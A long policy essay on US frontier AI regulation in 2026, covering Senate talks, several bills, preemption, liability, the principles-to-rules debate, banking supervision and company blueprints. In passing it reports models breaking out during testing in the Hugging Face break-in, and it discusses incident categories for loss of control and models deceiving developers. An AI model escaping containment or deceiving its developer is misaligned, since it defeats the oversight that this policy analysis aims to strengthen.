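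The figures of 50 people and $1 billion measure the size of a possible disaster, not its probability. Killing 60 people would exceed the first figure whether the chance of it happening was one in ten or one in ten million. The bill relies on the general standards "foreseeable", "material" and "imminent" to distinguish these cases. Before making a final finding, the department must apply any relevant methods the secretary has published, but the bill does not require the secretary to publish any.

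The reporting rules are more exact. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe one had occurred. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the June draft had allowed 15 days, and that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk. The Hugging Face break-in, which fell outside California's definition, would probably count as a loss of control.

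### Days of access

Several other proposals focus on giving the government access to models before their public release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act (S.5061) would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access at least 21 days before release. A bill to create an AI Safety Board would have required 45 days, but Cruz blocked it.

The bill from Warner, a Virginia Democrat, defines a frontier model without using a compute threshold. A model qualifies if it performs at a high level, or would after modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety (U.S. Senate, 2026). This definition would include a small but dangerous model, which addresses one of Newsom's concerns about SB 1047. But a company may not know whether the law covers its model until someone has tested it.

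According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, the NSA would get the model's weights, and a company that failed to comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. But King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the bill would not require government approval or make a company fix the problems the agency found. The company could therefore release a model on the 22nd day even if it had failed every test.

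President Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements and backed a voluntary accord. According to King & Spalding, his Executive Order 14409 lets companies choose whether to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would go further than Warner. His 2025 bill would require the Energy Department to set up a mandatory testing programme within 90 days, with fines of at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). In September 2026 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

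| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate talks | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Take reasonable steps against catastrophic risk, and prove it on request | Commerce secretary and government auditors | Government may block release; company may go to court |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 FLOP, with revenue and spending tests for most duties | Follow a framework that meets federal minimums; the largest companies must hire a verifier | Private auditors and licensed verifiers, under the Commerce Department | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency suspension |
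| Warner's S.5061 | High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk | Give access 21 days before release | NSA | At least $100,000 a day; no power to refuse release |
| Hawley's S.2938 | Amount of computing power used in training | Submit to federal testing | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day |
| Executive Order 14409 | Covered frontier models | None; companies may offer access up to 30 days before release | Federal government | None |

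A 21-day rule is a specific limit because anyone can check compliance by counting days. It regulates when officials see the model but doesn't limit how dangerous the model can be. The EU's code similarly sets exact deadlines but inexact safety thresholds.

Other members of Congress want rules for shutting AI systems down, or a ban on one kind of AI. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a bill on shutting AI systems down, and Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a "kill switch" bill in mid-September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that no votes had been scheduled on any of these ideas. A shutdown requirement is easier to check than a duty of reasonable care, because an inspector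 can ask the company to demonstrate a shutdown. But the demonstration would show little about whether anyone could shut down copies that the company no longer controls.

### Who should write the standards

On 16 September, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders about the talks. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called above all for any law to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. It also called for mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Five people signed individually, including Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman.

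Their main argument was that companies had released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, so they could not be trusted to write their own rules. The summer's incidents support part of this, since the public learned of the Hugging Face hack only because the companies involved chose to disclose it. The letter is less helpful on what the standards should say, because it names no test, threshold or date. Officials who took over setting them would have the same trouble measuring danger as the companies do.

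Who writes the threshold still matters while measurement is poor. A company tends to favour release when it is uncertain, because it loses money by waiting. A government has different incentives, though not always stricter ones. The Senate draft would give the power to the commerce secretary, who serves a president opposed to new AI rules and might never ask for proof. The FRONTIER Act partly remedies this by letting state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and sue under the federal law.

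*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators disagreed about who should do the testing. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories, which have long experience with nuclear weapons, to test the most powerful models. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that she later published her own framework for catastrophic risks.

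### Preemption

Above all, the AI industry and its allies wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, that is, to override them with federal law. Two earlier attempts had failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, after a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years fell apart (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*). That December, House leaders gave up on adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the defeats to the attempt to override state laws without offering a meaningful federal standard in return.

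The Senate draft was a more serious proposal because it offered something in return. A single national rule has advantages, since California, New York and Illinois already differ on incident deadlines and audits, and a developer cannot easily release a model in only some states. A federal government that can test models using classified knowledge of weapons is also better placed than a state to judge some of the worst risks.

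Whether this was a good trade depends on what "reasonable" would have meant. If Congress replaced SB 53 with an undefined duty of reasonable care, the public would lose a rule that courts can apply now to hold companies to their own published frameworks. It would gain a government power to block models. That power might prove far more valuable than the rule, or officials might never use it.

The wording could also affect lawsuits. Negligence is mostly state law, so a clause that overrides state "law" on catastrophic risk might bar injured people from suing unless Congress expressly preserved their claims. It might also give OpenAI an argument against California's pending case. The reports on the draft mention neither possibility.

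### Liability in place of regulation

Some people would rather have Congress make developers pay for the harm they cause and let developers choose their own precautions. Law360 reported that a House Democrat has proposed making it easier to sue AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, which signed the September letter, has a model bill for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful.

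Strict liability avoids the question that Reuters could not answer, because courts do not have to decide what was reasonable and officials do not have to set a threshold. The developer, who knows most about the model, decides which safeguards are worth adopting.

An example shows how this could improve on negligence. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would remove a one in 1,000 chance of a $20 billion accident. The expected harm is $20 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. Under negligence law, though, the victims have to show that a careful company would have bought it. If experts disagree and the company's lawyers put the chance of losing at 40 percent, its expected bill is

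0.4 × $20 million = $8 million,

and it saves money by going without. Under strict liability the expected bill is the full $20 million, so the company buys the safeguard.

The calculation works only if the company can pay. Strict liability does no more than negligence to deter a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. Compulsory insurance could help, but an insurer would have to price the same unknown probability. Victims would still need to prove that the model caused their injury. Strict liability also does not let anyone stop a release, whatever the company's own tests have found.

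Liability therefore seems better suited to harms of moderate size, where victims can identify the cause and the company survives the judgment. For the catastrophes the senators were discussing, liability can supplement regulation but cannot serve regulation's main purpose, which is to intervene before the harm occurs. Congress could adopt both, as long as a preemption clause does not accidentally remove the liability.

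### The stalled talks and the new Congress

The Senate had little time to reach an agreement. When Reuters described the draft, the House had only one week of work scheduled before the 3 November elections, and the Senate had three. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections was essentially gone.

On 14 September, Trump had said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which made the effort look less worthwhile. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Thune disagreed at least in part, telling reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming America's position in the AI race.

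*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that Cruz and Klobuchar both expected no committee action before the election. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill, so the committee could take it up only in the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress. He said he was frustrated, though he had himself cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

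The public record does not show which disagreement was decisive. The dispute over testing is the best documented, but disagreement over preemption had already caused two earlier efforts to fail. The vague duty may have made the talks easier, because senators who disagree about what developers should do can still agree that developers should act reasonably. Senators would have had to face their disagreement when they decided who could test a model and who could block it.

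Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Senate Democrats were already debating how to set AI rules quickly, and one senator proposed a special committee to do so, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* (2026). In early December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that the party was still working on its plans.

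Any bill that has not passed by 3 January, including the FRONTIER Act and Warner's bill, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, which would ordinarily go to Cantwell, so the committee should be more receptive to testing at the national laboratories. Democrats will still usually need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and they will need two-thirds of both houses to override a Trump veto.

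## The proposal to begin with principles and move to rules

Whoever drafts the next federal AI bill will again have to decide how much of the duty to spell out. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) offer a method for making that decision in *From Principles to Rules* and apply it to frontier AI. They advise governments to begin with broad principles, closely monitor how developers carry them out, and write more specific rules as knowledge grows.

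In this proposal, a principle is a general standard, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and a rule is a specific limit.

### A spectrum and three levels

Schuett and colleagues place principles and rules at opposite ends of a spectrum. A duty to keep risks "acceptable" is near the principles end. A duty to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release is more specific, and a duty to run a named test by a published protocol is near the rules end. Requirements within the same law can fall at different points, so a statute can set out safeguards in general terms while specifying exactly what paperwork developers must complete.

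Lawmakers can also choose where to put the detail:

- **Legislation** is the statute itself.
- **Regulation** means binding rules that an agency issues under the statute.
- **Voluntary standards** are technical specifications from bodies such as NIST or the International Organization for Standardization.

Detail normally increases from statute to regulation to standard. Under a rule-based approach, the statute may be fairly abstract, but the regulations are specific. For example, Congress told the FTC to set security standards, and the FTC required yearly penetration tests in its Safeguards Rule. Under a principle-based approach, the regulations stay abstract too, and even the voluntary standards add only a little detail.

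### Eight questions

Four questions determine how specific a requirement should be at most:

1. How well do experts understand the risk? If they understand it poorly, a rule may miss the danger or impose costs for nothing.
2. Is it clear what behaviour would reduce the risk? If not, a principle is safer.
3. How much do companies need legal certainty? The more they need it, the stronger the case for a rule.
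4. Do the companies' incentives match the public interest? If not, the government should either write a rule or watch closely how companies apply the principle.

Another four determine who should supply the detail:

1. Who has the expertise and the information?
2. How often will the requirement need updating, and who can update it most easily?
3. Whose incentives fit the purpose of the law? A regulator that cares only about accidents may ignore the cost to innovation, while a standards body full of industry representatives may ignore harm to outsiders.
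4. Can the body that delegates the work supervise it and take it back?

The framework does not weight its questions, and for frontier AI the answers conflict. Poor understanding of the risks favours principles. Developers' incentive to underinvest in safety seems to favour rules, but Schuett and colleagues doubt this, because a company that wants to cut corners can also exploit loopholes in a rule. They call their framework "a rather coarse tool". It is more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling one, since two officials who reach different conclusions can at least identify the question on which they differ.

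### Nine safety practices

Schuett and colleagues apply the questions to nine voluntary practices that the British government listed before its AI Safety Summit in 2023, treating each practice as if it were a legal requirement.

| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks with capability thresholds | Abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities |
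| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Abstract | The methods are new and change quickly |
| Reporting to governments and the public | Quite specific | It is fairly clear what to ask for |
| Security, including protection of model weights | In between | Security experts know a lot, but some attacks on AI systems are new |
| Channels for outsiders to report flaws | Specific for ordinary software, less so for models | Software companies have good schemes to copy, but flaws in models can be hard to fix |
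| Labels on AI-generated material | Rather specific | Other fields have standards to adapt |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract | Researchers disagree about priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques keep changing |
| Checks on training data | Quite abstract | Nobody knows the full range of dangers a dataset can create |

The answers to nearly every question favour specific rules for reporting. Officials know roughly what information they want, and many developers already publish model cards, short documents that describe a model and its test results. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information, which is an argument for leaving less to their judgement. Schuett and colleagues propose that regulators write the details. Agencies routinely collect information from companies, and industry has less influence over them than over standards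 bodies.

Suppose a statute required developers to be "appropriately transparent" about biological risks. A company could arguably comply with one sentence stating that its tests had raised no serious concerns. A regulation could instead require the company to report, by the day of release, the name of every biological test it ran and the number of attempts and successes. An official with a checklist would spot a missing figure in minutes. This requirement would work even if nobody had decided how many successes are too many, which is largely why reporting can already be governed by specific rules.

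Testing is much harder to prescribe because a model's score depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out what it can do by giving it tools, better prompts or extra training. A regulation might set 200 biology questions, fix the prompt, and require extra safeguards if a model answers more than half correctly. Suppose a new model gets 40 percent right, so the safeguards aren't required. The company's engineers then connect it to a search tool and let it check its work, and it gets 70 percent. The company has obeyed the rule but released a model that can score well above the threshold without the extra safeguards in place. Officials could add the search tool to the rule, but the next model might respond better to something else.

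The people who built a model are the most likely to know which tests work on it, so Schuett and colleagues want testing requirements to stay abstract in statutes, regulations and voluntary standards. A statute might require "adequate methods" of testing. A slightly firmer one might name the kinds of capability to test and require developers to involve independent testers and consider the results when deciding whether to release the model.

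A general duty to test for dangerous capabilities leaves the company to decide how thoroughly to test, and less thorough testing produces a lower score for those capabilities and an earlier release. Schuett and colleagues cite a survey in which 98 percent of 51 experts agreed that developers of highly capable AI should do such testing. That agreement is enough to justify a duty to test, but it doesn't help a regulator judge whether one company's testing was good enough.

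### The verdicts after 2025 and 2026

The evidence behind these verdicts dates from mid-2024, before California's SB 53 or the EU's code of practice existed. Lawmakers have since done much of what the verdict on reporting suggests. California, New York and the EU have all set deadlines for reporting incidents, and the EU's code also specifies a minimum number of sample test results.

But the Hugging Face break-in exposed a weakness in that verdict, because it fell outside California's definition of an incident. A legislature can set a precise reporting deadline long before it understands which events will need reporting. The deadlines and documents were ready for rules in 2024, but the definition of an incident probably needed a general clause for dangers that nobody had listed.

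The verdict on testing still looks right about methods and thresholds. The EU's code lets developers set the thresholds, and OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project showed that even a developer may be unable to measure whether a model has reached the threshold the developer set.

The rules for other parts of testing have become specific anyway. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit, and the EU's code sets a deadline for delivering test results to the regulator. Lawmakers can therefore treat the parts of testing separately, specifying who checks, when, and what the company must hand over, while leaving the method open for longer.

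The verdict on security most clearly needs revising. Schuett and colleagues describe security controls as protection against theft and leaks, which means keeping outsiders away from the model. But in the Hugging Face break-in, the models being tested broke in. A rule could require companies to test models' hacking skills on machines disconnected from the internet unless a regulator approves an exception. An inspector could check for a connection, and the risk is no longer speculative. The rule would be only a minimum, because a model might still find a way out and some useful tests may need live access. Still, by the questions Schuett and colleagues ask, this part of security now seems ready for a rule.

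### Oversight and expertise during the principles stage

Schuett and colleagues recommend principles only with two conditions attached. Without those conditions, the proposal would amount to little more than asking companies to be careful.

The first is close oversight. Regulators need the power to obtain information and to correct practices that violate the principles. They might require a safety case before a company releases a model, and might even station staff permanently in its offices. Independent organisations should also test the models and verify companies' claims, such as that they followed their own safety policies.

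The other condition is that governments urgently build expertise. Officials must be able to judge whether a safety case is convincing, and eventually to do so without outside help.

The case for principles also depends on seven assumptions. It assumes that experts understand the risks poorly and that safety practices are still new. It assumes that developers are best placed to invent better practices, but that their incentives differ from the public's. It also assumes that regulators lack expertise and information, that they can nonetheless assess a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules, and that the few large developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that if any of these assumptions is wrong, a more rule-heavy approach might be better, perhaps including a list of banned capabilities or a cap on training compute.

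The proposal depends heavily on its assumption about assessment. Although judging a plan often takes less skill than writing one, a regulator who rejects a safety case needs a reason that will survive a challenge, and "acceptable risk" may be no better a basis for one than "reasonable" security was in the LabMD case.

The idea of a sequence is older than the 2024 paper. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed three "building blocks":

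- a process in which experts, companies and the public develop safety standards;
- ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, such as mandatory disclosure and protection for whistleblowers;
- ways to secure compliance, from voluntary certification to fines and licences.

They expected companies to pilot safety practices, the better practices to become standards, and the standards eventually to become legal requirements. Governments could start on the standards and the disclosure at once. Licensing, which would require a company to get permission before releasing or even training a model, would come later and apply only to the most dangerous activities. They worried that acting too early would lock immature methods into law, and that industry could easily capture a regulator without experts.

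Several of the 24 contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies that benefit if strict enforcement starts late. This does not make the reasoning wrong, and the paper also concluded that self-regulation would probably not be enough. But it is a reason to ask who decides when to move from principles to rules.

### Supervisors with discretion

Schuett and colleagues leave open what close oversight would look like day to day. Wills gives a fuller answer, drawn from banking, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. A supervisor has access to a company's private information without first opening an investigation, and discretion over how to respond, both of which an ordinary inspector often lacks.

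For AI, Wills would begin with a ban. A company could not train a model above some compute threshold unless it submitted to supervision. It would then work like this:

1. The company reports regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results.
2. Supervisors ask for more when something worries them. They can read internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings.
3. At first they mostly give informal advice and spread good practices from one developer to another.
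4. If they find a serious risk, they can delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

Giving supervisors discretion partly solves the problem of the vague duty. The statute may require only "acceptable" risk, but a supervisor who has seen the model can tell a company to repeat a particular test with better tools before Friday's release, and both sides will know whether it has done so. Supervision would also reach models that a company uses only internally, which several existing laws cover poorly.

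Wills concedes that the same discretion can produce arbitrary decisions. He also warns that supervisors may become too deferential to an industry that could hire them at much higher pay, and that hackers may attack the regulator to steal the companies' secrets. In the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that supervision should be used only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, and he thinks frontier AI meets that test.

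The LessWrong essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* gives an idea of how many staff this would take. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, five frontier developers would need 75 to 100 supervisors, roughly double the safety staff of the EU's AI Office. That is a small number for a government, but few of the people who could do the work are in government now.

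Schuett and colleagues expect the regime to become more rule-based. Wills, by contrast, wants governments to hold off on rigid rules for now and scale up oversight if serious risks appear, which need not involve many rules. Good supervision might even delay rules, because what supervisors learn in private meetings does not automatically become published law.

### Northern Rock

Britain tried regulating its banks through principles and discretionary supervision. Schuett and colleagues cite British financial law as an example of this approach. The regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), set broad outcomes for firms and left their boards to work out how to achieve them.

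Northern Rock was then the country's fifth-largest mortgage lender. According to an American diplomatic cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, it had expanded quickly by borrowing short-term from other banks instead of relying on its customers' deposits. In August 2007 that lending dried up. Northern Rock had to ask the Bank of England for emergency help, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the government nationalised the bank the following February.

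The FSA's internal auditors reviewed its supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007. *FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008) reprints their main findings, including that the FSA failed to press the bank's management about the weakness of its business model as markets changed. Too few people were supervising the bank, and their managers did not properly check the work. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* reports that key meetings were not recorded. Pollock (2008), in *FSA's many failings*, noted that the auditors could not fully establish what had happened before a formal review of the bank in February 2006.

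That review had made things worse. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* recounts that an FSA panel decided Northern Rock deserved the lightest supervision available and extended the gap between major reviews from two years to three. A two-year gap would not have been enough either, since the next review would have fallen in February 2008, the month the bank was nationalised. Only somebody watching between reviews could have caught the problem in time, which is Wills's argument for continuous access to information.

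The FSA concluded that it had carried out the policy badly, and its board reaffirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation" (Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*). But the auditors worked for the FSA and were reviewing how its staff had supervised one bank, so they were never likely to conclude that the whole philosophy was wrong. The chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted that the supervision had been unacceptable but called it "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

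Thin supervision and vague principles probably made each other worse. A fixed cap on short-term borrowing would have let a junior official compare two numbers and object. Without one, somebody had to persuade the managers of a fast-growing bank that their whole strategy was dangerous, which takes confidence, seniority and time. Principles need more supervision than rules do, but Northern Rock got less. A government that followed Schuett and colleagues' advice to begin with principles, but postponed the hiring they also recommend, would repeat the FSA's mistake with a technology it understands less well than mortgages.

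### Making the rules arrive

The most serious objection to the proposal is that nothing in it requires the move to rules. Schuett and colleagues write that the approach should "likely become more rule-based" as best practices emerge and regulators gain capacity. They set no date for the change, name no event that would trigger it, and make nobody responsible for deciding when it should happen.

Delaying the move from principles to rules suits almost everyone. Developers keep their freedom, regulators avoid writing rules that a court may strike down, and legislators have already announced that they dealt with the problem. The condition for moving to rules may also never be met, because it depends partly on risks and methods becoming stable. If each generation of models brings new abilities and makes the old tests obsolete, officials can truthfully report every year that the science is still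 immature.

In another example from British banking, NAO's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* reports that in 2004 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA identified gaps in their ability to deal with a failing financial institution. They did some work on the problem but did not treat it as a priority, and three years later Northern Rock was failing.

Schuett and colleagues could reply that early rules also do harm. American nuclear regulation began with detailed requirements, which did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and which many people thought too burdensome. From the 1990s the regulator moved towards principles. OSHA's exposure limits from 1968 are another example. So a mechanism that forces the change from principles to rules should not produce a rule on schedule regardless of its quality. Lawmakers can choose from at least three mechanisms.

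A **deadline** requires the regulator to issue a rule by a certain date. The deadlines Congress set in 1990 for air pollution standards got the standards written, though mostly late. A deadline works better if missing it has a consequence. In its 1984 amendments to the hazardous waste law, Congress told EPA to set treatment standards by a series of dates ending in May 1990, and barred from landfill any hazardous waste that still had no standard by then. Industry therefore had as much reason as anyone to want the standards finished. The AI equivalent would be a strict default, such as no release without the regulator's approval, that applies until the regulator issues a testing rule.

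The drawback is that the date may arrive before anybody knows how to write the rule. A milder version would require the regulator either to issue the rule or to publish its reasons for waiting, answering each of the eight questions. That would not guarantee a rule, but the regulator would have to defend any delay.

A **sunset clause** makes part of a law expire. Developers gain by blocking renewal if the whole duty expires, but they have a reason to help write the replacement if only their freedom to choose their own methods does. A statute could let each company design its own biological tests until January 2029 and after that accept only tests the regulator has approved. The EU's code of practice is a similar stopgap, but the standard that will replace it has no date.

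An **automatic trigger** ties the change to an event. For example, a safety test could become compulsory for every frontier developer once three of the five largest use it, which would give the phrase "as best practices emerge" a measurable meaning. The threshold is hard to set. A threshold of one would let a single company impose its favourite test on its rivals, while a threshold of five would let the most reluctant company block the rule indefinitely. Companies might also avoid adopting a good test to keep it from becoming mandatory.

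Other triggers could depend on accidents or on what models can do. These respond to danger more directly than a date does, but someone has to detect the event, and the developer often knows about it first. If California had tied stricter rules to the first critical safety incident reported under SB 53, the Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered them. These triggers therefore need a backup date, so that the rules still change if nobody reports the event.

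## Proposals to tighten in steps: disclosure, testing, then limits on pace

Schuett and colleagues left open who should decide when principles become rules. Anthropic has been deciding for itself which rules to ask for and when. It backed disclosure laws in 2025. In June 2026 it asked for mandatory testing and for government power to block models, and by November it wanted a legal limit on how fast AI may be used to build better AI. OpenAI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also published plans for federal law in summer 2026. The three plans differ on who may stop a model and what should trigger stricter rules later.

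### Why disclosure came first

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why disclosure should come first in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). In 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law could have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could use to write narrower and stricter rules later. Anthropic therefore supported SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois.

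Amodei changed his position after his company developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that showed how serious a cybersecurity risk frontier AI had become. He concluded that the risks were "clearly here" and that disclosure was no longer enough. No statute had made such an event a trigger for stricter rules, so one of the companies those rules would bind announced that they were now needed.

### Anthropic's June framework

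Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework alongside the essay. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is the same as the EU's, but the financial criteria would probably exclude many developers that meet it. The framework would cover a company that spends billions on AI research and development but has no sales, while the FRONTIER Act and New York's law would leave out most such companies. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

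Developers would have to test for four risks:

- biological weapons;
- offensive cyber operations;
- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research and development that could accelerate the other three.

Many of the duties have deadlines. A developer would publish a report on all four risks every six months and certify each year that it had followed its own safety framework. It would report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But Anthropic took its definition of an incident largely from state law, so the Hugging Face break-in a month later would probably have fallen outside this rule, as it fell outside California's.

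Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, question the company and use its most capable models. It would then publish a review saying whether it agreed with the company's estimate of each risk. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones at random.

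Anthropic proposes fines for developers that fail to run the required evaluations, publish a framework or report an incident. The fines would rise with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue, though Anthropic proposes no percentage. Breaking the framework, which SB 53 already punishes, is not on the list, but a company that falsely certified its compliance would face a penalty.

### The power to block

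Amodei compares this stage to aviation, where aircraft must pass technical tests. He wants governments to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory.

Anthropic's framework offers legislators a menu of designs for this power. In the one it sets out most fully, an agency could act if it found any of four violations:

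1. The company had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The company or the evaluator had found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the company or bar it from releasing more models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

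An official can establish the first violation by checking what the company has published. The fourth depends on the word "significant", which is not defined by any number or test. An optional safeguard against abuse would allow the agency to act only on these four violations, never on its own estimate of the risk. If an evaluator then called a model's biological risk moderate while the agency's scientists thought it was severe, the agency would have to let the release go ahead. The evaluator would in effect make the decision, so the design would depend on the evaluator's independence.

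This caution has some basis. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by August the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases on criteria it had not specified.

One weakness of the aviation comparison is that engineers can test a wing or an engine against regulators' published standards, but nobody has comparable standards for a model's ability to escape control. Anthropic admits that frontier AI evaluation is a young discipline. It suggests that legislators could start with a lighter version of the blocking power and revisit it as models advance and evaluators gain experience.

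Amodei thought even this might not be enough, because the most powerful systems might come to resemble weaponisable nuclear materials more than aircraft, perhaps "relatively soon", and might then need more aggressive regulation. In June he thought it was too early to design those rules, and he did not describe a test result or event that would show when they were needed.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

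OpenAI published its own blueprint, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", eight days before Anthropic's framework. Khan (2026), in a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines what each of the blueprint's provisions would need in order to work.

OpenAI wanted Congress to copy the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal law and then preempt the states. Developers would test for severe risks, publish safety frameworks and hire an outside auditor every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline.

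Khan points out that this makes the requirement only as strong as CAISI's staffing. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, each evaluation takes one team all 30, and CAISI has two teams. If five developers submit models in the same week, three can go on sale without a finished evaluation. The other two can also go on sale, whatever CAISI finds. The blueprint relies on liability for severe harms to give its other duties some force, but states that liability as a single principle and leaves Congress to turn it into law.

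Khan also objects that OpenAI's plan depends on measurements nobody knows how to make. Two of its main concerns are loss of control and recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the development of AI, and there is no accepted way to evaluate either. "Severe risk" is also undefined, although the rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on it. She compares this to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

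The missing methods are a bigger problem if Congress preempts state laws. Congress can override those laws in a day, but the tests may take years to develop. Until then, developers would be free of SB 53 and subject to a federal regime that did not yet work. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until CAISI had published its methods. Anthropic's framework includes a similar safeguard. It opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures.

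OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the measurement methods together with the companies. Khan accepts that this might be quick, because the government currently lacks the necessary model access, techniques and staff. But the companies would then help design the tests they have to pass. She suggests public consultation whenever the agency changes a binding requirement. She adds that, with only about five frontier developers, the government might assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

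Her objection also applies to Anthropic's framework, since it covers loss of control and automated research as well. Anthropic's evaluator can at least publish a reasoned opinion before anyone agrees on a standard test. But if the opinion led to a ban, the company could bring its own expert to court, and the judge would face the same problem as in the LabMD case.

### Minimum standards for company frameworks

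ARI's August 2026 blueprint addresses the main weakness of SB 53, which is that each company decides how demanding its own framework will be. The blueprint would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would still write and publish their own frameworks, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for their contents.

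Each framework would cover five areas of risk, including the subjects on Anthropic's list, chemical and nuclear threats, and large-scale manipulation. For each area, the developer would have to define a threshold, based on test results or a model's behaviour, at which it must respond. Government examiners would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. ARI would eventually let accredited private firms share the work of checking compliance, but it would never delegate the decision on whether a framework was good enough.

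The regulator would revise the standards on a fixed cycle and could not lower the level of safety they provided. Suppose the first standards require a model's safeguards to withstand 100 hours of attack by expert testers, and one company then shows that its safeguards last 300 hours. The regulator could raise the requirement for everyone to 300 hours or more. This resembles the floor in the 1990 air pollution law, except that under ARI's proposal the regulator would use its judgement instead of a formula, so developers would find it harder to predict the next standard.

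ARI's blueprint settles who will write the limits and requires regular revision, but it does not contain the limits themselves.

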